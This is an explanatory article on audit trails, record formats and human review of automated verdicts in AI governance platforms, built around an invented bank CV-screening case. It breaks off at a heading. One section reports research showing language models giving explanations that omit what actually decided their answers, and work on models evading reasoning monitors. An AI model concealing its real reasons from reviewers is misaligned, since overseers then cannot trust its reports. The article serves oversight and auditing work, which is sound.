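# Audit trails and human review of automated verdicts in AI governance platforms

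## Automated verdicts in AI governance and the people who answer for them

An AI governance platform is software that an organisation uses to register, assess, approve and monitor its AI systems or the actions of its AI agents. An AI agent is software, usually built around a language model, that acts on someone's behalf, for example by querying a database, sending an e-mail or paying out a refund. Many platforms now automate part of the judging. A verdict is the platform's output on a case, such as approve, reject or refer to a person. It often comes with a risk level, a confidence score and a record of the steps that led to it. The record matters most when someone, such as an auditor, a regulator or a job applicant, disputes the verdict. That person needs to learn what the verdict was, on what basis it was reached and on whose authority, and needs a way to get it changed if it is wrong.

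*PASTA* (Yang, Kim and Yoon, 2026) compared ten commercial platforms and found four recurring parts: a registry of the organisation's AI systems, a module that grades their risks, automated tests of the models, and questionnaires that follow a particular law or standard. Five platforms offered all four.

### Verdicts on systems and verdicts on actions

The slower kind of verdict is about whether an organisation may put a whole AI system into use. In May 2026, Credo AI, which sells a governance platform, released an agent called GAIA for this work. *Announcing General Availability of Govern AI Assistant (GAIA)* (Aldana and Stewart, 2026) describes how a user uploads a project plan and the agent drafts a description of the system, answers the intake questionnaire, and proposes risks and matching controls from the company's libraries. People then edit, reject or approve each suggestion. Such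 products are a response to backlogs. *Governance at the Speed of AI* (Aldana, 2026) mentions a team that could approve six projects in the time that a hundred new requests came in. This is a vendor's anecdote about the problem its product addresses, but it does explain why a team would want to automate the paperwork, though Aldana also writes that "the answer isn't to automate decisions."

PASTA, a research tool built by Yang and colleagues, automates the assessment itself. A developer fills in a structured description of the AI system, which took the 12 practitioners in their user study 28 minutes on average. A language model then compares the description with the text of five policies, including the EU AI Act, and scores how far the system violates each provision. This automated step takes under two minutes and costs about three dollars. The violation scores had a rank correlation of 0.63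 with the consensus of human experts, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. That is good enough to point a team towards likely problems, but the experts would still have ranked many provisions differently, so somebody has to decide what to do with the result.

The faster kind of verdict decides whether a single action by one agent may run. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, made such a check generally available in March 2026. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), a gateway intercepts each request an agent makes to a tool and evaluates it against written rules before allowing or denying it. One sample rule in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* permits a refund only if the user is John and the amount is below $500. Microsoft published an open-source toolkit with the same function a month later. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance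 Toolkit* (2026) reports that a check takes less than 0.1 milliseconds in 99% of cases.

The service that does the checking is called a policy decision point. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) describes one that can allow an action, deny it, or require a person's approval. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) explains how a similar system chooses its answer. If any matching rule forbids the action, the system denies it, even if other rules permit it. Otherwise, the system sends the action to a person if a matching rule requires review, if a required piece of evidence (such as a change approval) is missing or unacceptable, or if no rule matches. The remaining actions run without human review.

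The client software in Shaw's system waits two seconds for an answer, which is too short for a person to read a case file. For most calls, the person who wrote the rule has therefore already made the judgment. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues state explicitly that their system has this limit. It applies policies that an organisation has already adopted and does not decide whether the organisation complies with the law.

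*Data Product MCP* (Tonnarelli, Scaramuzza et al., 2026) describes a marketplace for company data where employees request access to a dataset and state their purpose. Depending on the dataset's settings, the marketplace either grants the request automatically or passes it to the dataset's owner, along with a language model's warnings about possible policy conflicts. The system also automatically checks each query made under that permission before it runs.

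### An invented example: the bank and the CV-screening tool

In a hypothetical case, a bank wants to buy a CV-screening tool that ranks job applicants, and its recruitment department submits the tool to the bank's AI governance platform for approval. Four agents handle the request. The intake agent records what the tool does, who in the bank owns it and whose data it processes. The document agent reads the supplier's technical description. The testing agent runs the tool on sample CVs and compares how it ranks men and women. The verdict agent combines their findings and returns "approve with conditions, risk medium, confidence 0.86". The conditions are that a recruiter must read every application before the bank rejects it and that the testing agent must repeat its tests whenever the supplier updates the tool.

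An event is a single occurrence in the process, such as an agent reading a document, running a test or reaching the verdict. The event log stores these events in time order. An audit trail is an event log that is complete, attributable and protected enough for an outsider to reconstruct and check the verdict. Most of the difficulty is in turning an event log into an audit trail. Suppose the bank's log contains the line "test finished, 14:32, passed". The line records the event and the correct time, but an outsider cannot tell which version of the tool the agent tested, on which CVs, or what counted as a pass. The recorded time is also weak evidence if any database administrator could have changed the line last week.

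The risk level, here "medium", grades how much harm the tool could do, for example by pushing qualified applicants down the list for years before anyone notices. The confidence score, here 0.86, is meant to show how likely the verdict is to be correct. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) defines the score slightly differently, as a statistical measure of how certain or reliable a model's output is, often expressed as a percentage. A model can give a wrong verdict a high confidence score. The score is well calibrated if 86 out of 100 verdicts that receive it are correct, but the score alone can't show whether they are. A high score also doesn't mean a low risk, since a platform may give a high score to the verdict that a tool is dangerous.

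The reviewer is the person who can confirm, change or reverse the automated verdict. In the bank, the reviewer is a member of the risk department. If her decision differs from the verdict, the override also becomes an event. The EDPS checklist recommends that a reviewer's task description explicitly state the power to override, and that reviewers be able to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal if they suspect a wider fault.

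Fast verdicts begin once the tool is in use. Suppose the bank lets it send e-mails. Each time it tries to send a rejection, a policy decision point holds the message until a recruiter has read the application. This works only if someone has turned the first condition of the approval into a rule that the policy decision point can apply. Otherwise, the condition exists only in the approval file, and the tool sends rejections without waiting for a recruiter.

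### Approving, monitoring and checking afterwards

"Human in the loop," the usual phrase for the reviewer's involvement, covers several different roles. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, points out that a person may approve a plan, confirm a transaction, watch a stream of actions or investigate an incident, and that each role comes with different information and a different workload.

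The bank's reviewer could act at any of three points. She could have to approve the verdict before it takes effect, so that "approve with conditions" remains a proposal until she signs. She would then be judging from documents and test results, before the tool has ranked any real applicants. Alternatively, the verdict could take effect automatically while she monitors the tool's rankings, with the power to suspend the verdict. Or she could check afterwards, by comparing a sample of last quarter's verdicts with what happened. She would have the best evidence at this point, but some applicants would already have lost their chance at a job.

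The names for these positions vary between sources. The European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines list human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command approaches. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes people as in the loop when they approve each decision, on the loop when they monitor and step in on exceptions, and over the loop when they set objectives and review overall performance. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) adopts a taxonomy in which periodic review of logs also counts as "on the loop". A human "on the loop" in a contract or policy may therefore be someone who can stop a harmful action or someone who only reviews the logs afterwards.

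There is also disagreement about where in the process human review protects people best. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) gives the most weight to real-time oversight, because the person can still intervene before the output takes effect. In the taxonomy that Faas and colleagues use, someone who must approve every output is a component of the process, and routine approval provides no oversight. Both points can hold. Early review gives a reviewer the chance to prevent harm, but she uses it only if she forms her own view. Approving each step is impractical when an agent takes hundreds of small ones, so many systems pause for a person only at certain signals. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) lists sensitive data, irreversible operations and low confidence as typical signals.

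When an agent consults a human matters more than what the consultation is called. If the agent has already done something irreversible by then, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* classes the exchange as notification, since there is nothing left to control. Faas and colleagues observed a different problem with later checks over three months at a German university. Eight tutors reviewed logs of conversations between 159 students and an AI learning assistant and wrote feedback on the assistant's answers. The lecturer wanted to establish the quality of the feedback before exposing students to any changes, so the team used it to update the model only once. The tutors remained unsure whether their work made any difference. Eight tutors on one course are a small sample, but the problem applies generally. A later check improves future verdicts only if somebody uses its findings to change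 the system, and past verdicts stay uncorrected unless somebody reopens them.

### What accountability requires

Putting a person in one of these positions does not by itself make anyone accountable. In the standard definition, which comes from public administration, Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which may be a superior, a court, an audit office or a journalist, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences ranging from fines and dismissal to public embarrassment. Bovens insists on the possibility of consequences because it separates being held to account from merely handing over information.

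Accountability for automated verdicts also requires a way to correct them. Bovens's definition is about what happens to the actor, but an applicant whom the bank wrongly rejected gains little if someone in the risk department is reprimanded. She needs someone with the power to reopen her case and change the result. The EDPS checklist covers this with accessible appeal mechanisms for the people affected. Accountability for a verdict therefore requires an identifiable party who must explain it, someone able to question that party, consequences if the explanation fails, and a way to correct the verdict.

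The bank's log supplies little of this. Its last entry attributes "approve with conditions" to the verdict agent. Software cannot owe anyone an explanation or suffer a consequence, so a person or an organisation has to answer for the verdict. That could be the reviewer who signed, the head of recruitment who wanted the tool, the tool's supplier, the platform's vendor or the bank as a whole. Who is legally answerable depends on statutes and contracts. A log can show that the reviewer clicked "confirm" at 16:05, but that does not establish whether she had the authority, time and information to do anything else. The EDPS warns in its 2025 paper against using a human in the process to deflect accountability for the system's decisions. One of its examples is the algorithm that the English exam regulator Ofqual used in 2020 to standardise school grades. About 40% of students received lower grades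 than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

A log is also weaker evidence than it appears. *Traccia* (Naik, Saroj and colleagues, 2026), which describes a governance platform built on execution records, distinguishes recording what software did from enforcing a policy, since recording a forbidden action does not stop it. Shaw deliberately broke parts of a policy decision point and compared its records with what the client software had received. In those tests, 4,548 decisions reached the client after its two-second deadline. All of them were logged, but an auditor could not infer from an "allow" in the log that the action had run. In a disputed refund, for example, such an entry would show that the payment was permitted, but not that the customer received the money.

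Even a perfect log of a fast verdict mostly proves that a rule matched. If the AWS sample rule blocks a refund of 600 dollars, the record can show the amount, the limit and the answer, but it cannot justify the limit. The person who chose 500 dollars, or their department, has to do that, although they never saw the case. In the invented bank, the equivalent choice is how large a gap between men's and women's rankings the testing agent accepts as a pass. If the record leaves out who set that threshold, every later question goes to the reviewer, who may have had no say in it.

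The log is still necessary. Bovens calls openness a very important prerequisite for accountability, because a forum without information has nothing to ask about. But he does not consider openness to be accountability in itself, since nobody in particular has to look. In the bank's case, the applicants whom the tool ranked low have the strongest reason to look at the log, but they have no access to it. They may not even know that an automated decision was made, as the EDPS notes of such decisions in general.

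## What the record of a verdict should contain

An outsider who disputes the approval of the CV-screening tool needs far more than the bank's log line "test finished, 14:32, passed". The missing facts arise at different moments and often in different systems, so the record of a verdict is usually a set of linked events under one case number. Under one draft on the website of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, the records of an agent's work have to connect intent, delegation, authorisation and execution. At the bank, these are the recruitment department's request, the division of work among the four agents, the approval, and the moment when someone switches the tool on.

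### A sample record for the CV-screening tool

The table sets out an invented record of the bank's verdict, with the question that each field lets an outsider answer.

| Field | Entry | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Case | 2026-114: CV-screening tool, supplier's release 4.2 | Which system does the verdict cover? |
| Agent | Verdict agent 1.8, at the request of user r-207 in recruitment | Which software reached the verdict, and who set it to work? |
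| Time | 9 November 2026, 14:41:07 UTC | What could the agent have known by then? |
| Evidence read | Supplier's technical description of 2 October, pages 1–38 of 52; test report T-3 | What did the agent rely on, and what did it miss? |
| Versions | Model name and release; verdict prompt 12; hiring-tool policy 3 | Would the same request get the same treatment today? |
| Tool call and result | Ranking test with 400 sample CVs, 14:20 to 14:32; top quarter contains 52 of 200 men and 48 of 200 women | What did the test find? |
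| Rule | Gap of at most 5 percentage points; head of model risk set this limit on 3 March 2026 | What counted as a pass, and who chose it? |
| Verdict | Approve, if a recruiter reads every application before a rejection and the testing agent repeats its tests after each update | What did the platform conclude? |
| Risk level | Medium: serious harm, low likelihood, under the bank's risk matrix 5 | How much harm could the tool do, and by what method did the platform grade it? |
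| Confidence | 0.86: 43 of 50 repeated runs gave this verdict | What does the number measure? |
| Action | Tool live at 16:07; rule that holds rejection e-mails live at 16:07 | Did the verdict and its conditions take effect? |

The agent field identifies both the software and the person it acts for. GitLab's *Audit AI events* documents a beta feature of the company's software-development platform that records the two separately. By default, GitLab attributes an agent session to a service account, which belongs to software, and stores the name of the person who started the session in separate fields. Without that name, an investigator who knew which program acted still wouldn't know whom to ask about the reason.

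The evidence field should list what the agent read, since a list of uploaded files shows only what was available. In the sample, the agent stopped at page 38 of 52. If the supplier admits on page 45 that the tool ranks people with career breaks too low, an outsider can see from this field why the agent missed it.

The record should include the versions of the model, prompt and policy used for each verdict. If the bank switches models, rewords the verdict agent's prompt or tightens its policy, a request that would have been approved may be rejected. When two similar requests get different verdicts, an investigator who has all three versions on file can change one at a time to look for the cause.

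The record should include the raw counts behind a test result as well as the verdict. In the sample, 26% of the men and 24% of the women reach the top quarter, so the tool passes because the 2-point gap is within the 5-point limit. But with 200 different CVs in each group, the standard error of that gap is about 4.3 points, so the result is compatible with a true gap well above the limit. An outsider can calculate this and ask for a larger test only if the record includes the counts.

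For a similar reason, the record should include how the scores were calculated. A confidence of 0.86 could be a number the model gave when asked, or the success rate of similar past verdicts. Here it is the share of repeated runs that agreed, which doesn't establish that the verdict is correct, because all 43 agreeing runs could have made the same mistake.

The action has its own entry because a logged "allow" does not prove that the action ran, as Shaw's tests showed. The bank's conditions likewise need their own entries, so that an outsider can see when the rule on rejection e-mails took effect.

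### The review as an event of its own

If the platform merely changes the case from "proposed" to "approved" when the reviewer signs, the record loses the difference between what the agent proposed and what a person decided. A separate review event for the sample case could look like this:

> Reviewer k-031 works in the risk department and has authority to reject. The reviewer opened the case at 15:48 and closed it at 16:05. Screen layout 7 showed the summary and test counts but hid the verdict and both scores until 15:59. Before seeing the verdict, the reviewer favored rejection because nobody had tested the tool on older applicants. Afterward, the reviewer favored approval with conditions because the supplier promises an age test by 30 November. The reviewer did not override the verdict.

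If the log held only the reviewer's number, the time 16:05 and the word "confirmed", she would appear to have agreed with the agent all along. The fuller record shows that she had a serious objection and dropped it in exchange for a promise. It also shows that the age test is not among the conditions of the approval. Unless somebody adds it, nothing will happen if the supplier misses the date.

The platform can record the reviewer's initial view only by asking for it before displaying the verdict. Otherwise an auditor can't tell from the record whether she agreed independently or deferred to the verdict. The event should also identify the screen layout and the data on it, so that an auditor can reconstruct what she saw. A test report, for example, may have been in the system but three clicks away from the screen where she confirmed the verdict.

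The times at which a reviewer opens and closes a case set an upper limit on how long she spent on it. If the case was open for seventeen minutes, she may still have read none of it, since she could have been on the telephone. An interval of eight seconds is much more informative, because nobody can read a 52-page case in that time.

The record should contain as much detail when a reviewer confirms a verdict as when they override it. Overrides are easy to notice and usually come with an explanation, but an applicant who complains about the tool will be complaining about a verdict that the reviewer confirmed.

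### The Agent Audit Trail draft

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) is one company's detailed proposal for a common format for logging what AI agents do. The current version, dated 19 August 2026, is an Internet-Draft, a working document that expires after six months. According to its front page, it should be cited only as work in progress. The IETF lists the first version, from March, as an individual draft with no place in its publication process.

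Every record must have twelve fields:

- an identifier for the record, one for the agent and one for the session
- the agent's software version
- the time of the event
- the type of action, such as a tool call, a decision or an escalation to a person
- the details of that action
- the outcome, which is success, failure, timeout, denied or escalated
- a trust level from L0 to L4
- the identifier of the previous record
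- a hash of the previous record
- the record phase, meaning whether the software wrote the record before, during or after the action

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data. Any change to the data changes the fingerprint, so a chain of hashes makes later edits visible. The trust level describes how thoroughly someone has verified the agent's identity, so a high level is not evidence that the verdict is correct.

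In this format, a fully compliant record can omit much of what the bank's sample record contains, including the model's name, the risk score, the confidence score and the reference to the governing policy. When the scores are present, they are numbers between 0 and 1, and Sharif defines no field for how the agent arrived at them. Storage costs hardly explain why the format requires so little, since Sharif estimates that an agent producing 10,000 records a day fills 10 to 20 megabytes, even with the optional fields.

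The format also records little about human review. An optional override object holds the reviewer's identifier (preferably a pseudonym or role), a free-text reason and the action the agent would otherwise have taken. An escalation record adds why the agent turned to a person and to whom. No field records when the reviewer opened the case or what she thought beforehand, and what the agent sent her appears only as an optional hash. A plain confirmation has no obvious place, since none of the seven action types is a review.

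The draft is stronger on timing. Sharif added the record phase in August because a log that software writes after an action can satisfy every formatting rule without showing that any check took place before the agent acted. When a decision ends in a denial or an escalation, the software must now write the record before the action would run. For high-risk systems under the EU AI Act, the same applies to any action that moves money, changes something outside the system or hands work to another agent. Such an action produces two records, one for the authorisation and one for the result. For the bank's rejection e-mails, the software would write one record when the policy decision point holds a message for the recruiter, one when it authorises sending, and one when the message has gone out.

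This rule has two weak points. The recording software labels the phase itself, so software that is faulty or designed to deceive can label a record "before" even if it was written after the action. Also, "success" means that the agent had permission in a record written before the action, but that the action worked in a record written afterwards, so anyone who counts successful payments by searching for that word will also count authorisations.

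Sharif's sample trail documents a payment agent's transfer of 500 pounds in six records. An auditor can see that the agent screened the payment against a sanctions list, found no match, and approved the payment under version 3.2 of a payment policy, with confidence 0.97 and risk 0.12. The recipient and the reasoning appear only as hashes, and the amount is readable only because it is in a field meant for the action's estimated cost.

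Sharif's draft is unreliable on the AI Act. It says Article 12(2) requires logging to conform to recognised standards or common specifications, but that wording comes from the Commission's 2021 proposal and is not in the adopted article. The adopted Article 12(2) lists the purposes that logs must serve. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a guide from the German electrotechnical association, summarises these as detecting risks and significant modifications, monitoring the system after sale, and letting deployers oversee its operation. Sharif's compliance checklist also presents four minimum contents for logs, including the reference database and the people who verified a match, as if they applied to every high-risk system, but VDE explains that they apply to remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd.

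Sharif's date for the Act's full application, 2 August 2026, is also out of date. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the rules for certain high-risk systems to December 2027 and the rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products to August 2028. The October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) also says the Act is expected to take full effect in 2028. These problems do not make the record format worse, but a company should not use the checklist as evidence of compliance.

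### Two standards for AI system logs

The international standard ISO/IEC 24970 and the European standard prEN 18229-1 ("prEN" marks a draft), both on logging, are also in preparation. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that the international text supplies the technical specification and the European one adapts that specification to the AI Act. Sharif's draft cites both under wrong titles, as standards on life cycle processes and on transparency.

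*Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft of ISO/IEC 24970 from the European standards committee CEN, groups events for logging under three headings. Operation covers software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, and users' requests and their outcomes. Automated monitoring includes signs of unwanted bias and of model drift, a gradual change in how a model performs. Human oversight covers human interventions. A log entry can contain a time, a source, an event type, the data itself and a severity grade.

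The required contents mostly concern malfunctions. In VDE's summary they include error codes, severity, the operation that failed, retries, fallbacks and escalation, along with context such as times and component identifiers. An engineer needs all of this to find out why a system crashed. But the bank's verdict may be wrong without any malfunction. If the agent skips 14 pages and the software raises no error, a log that concentrates on errors will do little to explain the verdict. Under the same draft, a designer could log the request, the evidence and the decision in full, but only if somebody judges them relevant to the system's risks.

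This flexibility is deliberate. The introduction to the ISO draft acknowledges that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running. But the technical documentation must explain and justify the criteria for choosing events and any limits imposed by privacy, so an auditor can at least find out what the designers left out and why.

CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the draft of prEN 18229-1, defines an event to include an expected change that does not occur. If the supplier installs release 4.3 of the bank's tool and the required new test does not follow, an ordinary log has no entry for the missing test, because there was no software action to log. Under this definition, the missing test is an event that the bank could record.

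The same draft defines traceability, in the context of Article 12, as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning. The reconstruction must be good enough for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The CV-screening tool could pass both checks and still have ranked a rejected applicant wrongly, so logs that meet this definition may satisfy a regulator without giving her any evidence to challenge her ranking.

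Neither standard was fully in place in early December 2026. ISO/IEC 24970 is further along and, according to Smith, had reached the final draft stage by June. *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a project page of the German standards body DIN, already uses the number ISO/IEC 24970:2026, which suggests that the international edition is out or imminent, but it still labels the European edition a final draft. The draft of prEN 18229-1 went out for comment only in May 2026, and CEN's catalogue entry gives May 2027 as the publication date. It could appear earlier, because the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) reports that the standards bodies now allow a draft that wins the vote at the comment stage to skip the final vote.

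Even after a standard is published, a company that follows it can presume that it meets the matching requirements of the Act only once the EU has cited the standard in its Official Journal. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced this step in October for EN 18286, a quality management standard. The European logging standard has not yet been cited.

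### An agent's reasons as claims to test

Platforms can also store the verdict agent's explanation, for example "I approved the tool because the gap between men and women is within the limit." This is often the most readable part of the record and the first thing a busy reviewer looks at. But the model may have reached the verdict for reasons other than the ones it gives.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested whether a model's written reasoning mentions what decided its answer. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a planted hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain answer. In the cases where the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. The models are old and the hints were artificial, so these rates do not carry over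 to a current verdict agent. The results still show that a fluent, step-by-step explanation can leave out what decided the answer.

A study of hiring is closer to the bank's case. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had language models decide which applicants to interview. When they added realistic details, such as a company description and an instruction to be selective, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups, in favour of Black and female candidates. The models also picked up on indirect cues, such as an applicant's college, but their written reasoning showed no sign of this, so an auditor who read only the explanations would have found nothing wrong.

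Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) present evidence on the other side in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. They argue that written reasoning is much more informative when a task is too hard for the model to solve without writing out the steps. An agent that has to combine a 52-page document with test results may need to write out the steps for part of its work, but nobody can tell which part from the explanation alone.

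The record should present the agent's explanation as the agent's own statement, separate from the events that other software recorded. Some claims in it are easy to check. If the agent writes that it read the whole technical description, the evidence field shows that it did not. Testing a claim about what caused the verdict requires an experiment. An investigator can change the gap in the test report to 8 points, leave everything else unchanged and run the verdict agent again, preferably fifty times because its answers vary. If it still approves in most runs, the gap did not decide the verdict, even if the agent wrote that it did.

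### Replay, privacy and deletion

Replay means running a verdict again from its original inputs, and it requires those inputs in readable form. It also requires the same model, which the supplier may have withdrawn, so the record should keep the original output as well. However, the inputs often contain personal data, and a bank that keeps every applicant's CV for years in case somebody wants to rerun a ranking creates a new risk for the people it is supposed to protect.

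Sharif resolves the conflict in favour of privacy by requiring audit records to hold only hashes of raw inputs and outputs. Suppose an applicant claims that the tool ignored her degree. If she still has the exact file she submitted, an auditor can hash it, compare the result with the record and confirm that the tool received that file. If nobody has kept the file, the hash shows only that the tool received something, and the auditor can neither read it nor run the ranking again. Even a copy she has opened and saved again may no longer match, because changing one byte changes the hash.

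The same problem arises when the record keeps only a hash of the agent's reasoning. The bank could later produce a text and prove that it is the original, but an outsider could not read it without the bank's cooperation. The bank would then control the evidence in a dispute where it has the most to lose.

Hashes also protect privacy less well than they seem to, because an attacker can guess content that is short or predictable. If the only parameter of a tool call is a date of birth, a century of birthdays gives about 36,500 possible values. At Sharif's benchmark of 0.01 milliseconds per hash, a computer can try them all in less than half a second. Mixing a long secret value into the data before hashing prevents this, but the bank then has to keep the secret for as long as it wants to prove anything with the hash. Sharif writes that nobody can reverse the hash of the full content to recover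 the data, but also acknowledges in the instructions on erasure that a record can contain personal data "even in hashed form".

A workable compromise is to keep two stores, linked by the record identifier. The audit trail holds the verdict, versions, rules, times and hashes, while a separate store with tighter access holds the documents. Sharif allows this arrangement for debugging. For disputes, it is nearly indispensable, provided that an independent auditor can access the second store. Vendors do not always fill that store. GitLab does not store its AI audit events until a customer enables storage, and for some automated workflows it keeps the status, timing, model and tool names but no prompts, responses or tool content. An auditor could establish that such a session took place and how long it lasted, but not what the agent read.

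For its approval verdict, the bank can avoid most of the conflict by testing the tool on CVs of invented people and keeping those indefinitely. The conflict is harder to avoid with rankings of real applicants. Redaction helps, but if the bank blacks out first names and women's colleges, nobody can later test whether the tool reacted to them. Replacing each name with another that carries the same signal preserves more of the evidence. Before deleting the original, the bank should run the ranking on the redacted copy to see whether the result stays the same. It should also record who made the changes and under which rule.

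An audit trail has to include an explanation for any deleted record. When someone exercises the right to erasure under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, Sharif's format replaces the affected record with a "tombstone". The tombstone keeps the record's identifier, time and links to neighbouring records, and adds the date of deletion and a reason. It also stores the hash of the original, so that verification software accepts the break in the chain. An outsider can then see that a record existed and that somebody removed it.

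The tombstone is a serious drawback in disputes because the rest of the record is deleted too, including any scores and the reason for an override. The stated ground for deletion is also only a code that the operator enters, and an organisation with an embarrassing record has a motive to enter it. The bank should therefore log who requested the deletion and who approved it, and first check whether the case is in dispute, since the GDPR exempts data needed for a legal claim from erasure. If the bank keeps the CV in the separate store from the start, it can erase the CV and keep the verdict, the rule and the reviewer's reasons.

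## Keeping the record complete and unaltered

A detailed record of the bank's verdict is of little use if somebody can alter it later or if a database crash erases its last entries. Cryptography can reveal alterations, but preventing loss depends mostly on whether the software writes the record before or after it gives its answer.

### The hash chain

In a hash chain, each record carries a fingerprint that covers its own content and the fingerprint of the record before it. Shaw, whose policy decision point keeps one chain per customer, gives the formula:

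h(i) = SHA-256( h(i−1) ‖ e(i) )

Here e(i) is the i-th event, written in a fixed format so that equal events always produce equal bytes. The sign ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end, and SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any input into 64 characters. The chain starts from a fixed value, h(0). With invented fingerprints shortened to four characters, three of the bank's records could look like this:

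| Record | Event | Input to the hash | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Testing agent reports a gap of 2 points | h(0) and record 1 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Verdict agent returns "approve with conditions" | 7c1e and record 2 | b40a |
| 3 | Reviewer confirms the verdict at 16:05 | b40a and record 3 | 19f3 |

Suppose an administrator shortens record 2 to "approve". An auditor who recomputes the record's fingerprint gets, say, e852, which does not match the stored b40a. If the administrator replaces b40a with e852, the mismatch moves to record 3, because the platform computed that record's fingerprint, 19f3, from b40a.

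However, the administrator can also recompute record 3, and then the whole chain verifies again. SHA-256 uses no secret, so a chain only reveals edits by people who cannot recompute every affected fingerprint. The file log in Microsoft's *Audit Logging & Compliance*, a tutorial for its governance toolkit, gives each entry a code that can only be computed with a secret key. An intruder without the key cannot alter entries undetected, but the organisation that runs the log has the key and still can.

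Deleting record 3 takes even less effort. Records 1 and 2 still link correctly, so the shorter chain verifies without any recomputing, and an auditor would conclude that nobody had reviewed the verdict. This is called truncation, and it is easy to overlook. *Janus* (Arslan, 2026) describes a tamper-evident log for AI agents that make payments. Its verifier detected every attack in a test suite that removed pieces from the middle of exported logs, but it still accepted a log with its end cut off. Arslan fixed this by having the verifier check a signature over the list of pieces.

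Sharif's draft format partly protects against deletion. Each session should end with a closing record that contains a hash over the whole session and, ideally, the number of records. A session without a closing record counts as "orphaned". But a crash also leaves a session without one, so a deliberate deletion can look like a crash.

### Merkle trees and outside anchors

Checking a chain from start to finish requires every record in it, but a Merkle tree makes it possible to check a single record. With four records, the software hashes each one, hashes the results in pairs, and then hashes the two new results together into a single value, the root. As transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains, changing any record changes every hash above it, including the root.

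To prove that record 2 is in the tree, the bank supplies the hash of record 1 and the combined hash of records 3 and 4. The auditor hashes record 2, combines it with these two values and compares the result with the root. For 100,000 records the proof needs only 17 hashes. A rejected applicant could use such a proof to confirm that the log contains the record of her case, without seeing anyone else's. The method takes little computing time. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) tested a prototype that took 97 milliseconds to build and sign a tree over 100,000 records, and 4 microseconds to check a proof.

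A signed checkpoint is a root that the log's operator signs at intervals. It becomes useful when someone else keeps a copy. IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021) applies the idea to public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. The operator of such a log can prove that its current state contains everything an earlier state contained, so it cannot drop an entry covered by an old checkpoint without detection. The general principle appears earlier in Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), in which auditors challenge an untrusted log keeper to prove that past events are still there.

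Without an outside copy, a signature on the log proves only who signed it, so an operator could sign two different histories and show each auditor the more convenient one. Arslan acknowledges that in Janus, anyone who holds the log's signing key can write a consistent false history.

The remedy is anchoring, which means giving the latest hash to a party the operator does not control, such as an external auditor or a timestamping service. If the bank did this with 19f3 at 17:00, a log with the verdict shortened or the review removed would not match that hash the next morning. Sharif recommends storing each session's hash in a separate system where software can only add entries, and Microsoft's tutorial suggests publishing the root for external auditors. Arslan has designed anchoring but not built it.

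Anything written since the last anchor can still be deleted. In Shaw's exported logs, up to several hundred events at a time did not yet have even a signed checkpoint. An anchor also cannot restore a missing record, so the bank still needs backups. There may be a few hundred approval verdicts a year, so the bank could e-mail the latest hash to its auditor after each one.

### No decision without a record

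Beshane explains that if a system answers before writing the record to disk, the agent may already be acting while the record exists only in memory. A crash during that time erases the record, and cryptography cannot recover it. To guarantee that evidence survives a crash, a system must write the record and wait until it is safely stored before answering.

Shaw's policy decision point follows this rule. For every action that an agent proposes, it works through seven steps:

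1. It checks that it and its policy engine have the same version of the rules.
2. It reads counters, such as how often the agent has repeated a call.
3. It looks up the tool and the target of the action.
4. It evaluates the rules with two separate engines, which must agree.
5. It checks delegated permissions, emergency stops, human approvals and the budget.
6. It adds the event to the customer's hash chain and waits for the database to store it on disk.
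7. It builds the answer and sends it.

If a step fails, the service returns an error and no decision, except that it can proceed without the counters for agents on less strict settings.

Shaw breaks "complete" down into five properties that a program can check:

- **Answer recorded:** if a client received a decision, the chain contains exactly one record of it, with the same outcome.
- **Single record:** no request has two decision records.
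- **No phantom record:** every decision record belongs to a request that a client really sent.
- **Chain intact:** the sequence numbers have no gaps and every fingerprint is correct.
- **Fail mode honoured:** the client software follows its instructions when it gets no decision.

One such instruction, fail-closed, tells the client to block the action. The other, fail-open, lets the action run, but the client first writes a gap marker to its own disk. The marker records that the action ran without a decision, and the client sends it to the central log later. Customers should check which instruction they have, because Shaw's product is fail-open by default, even for agents whose rules are supposed to block actions.

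### Breaking the recorder on purpose

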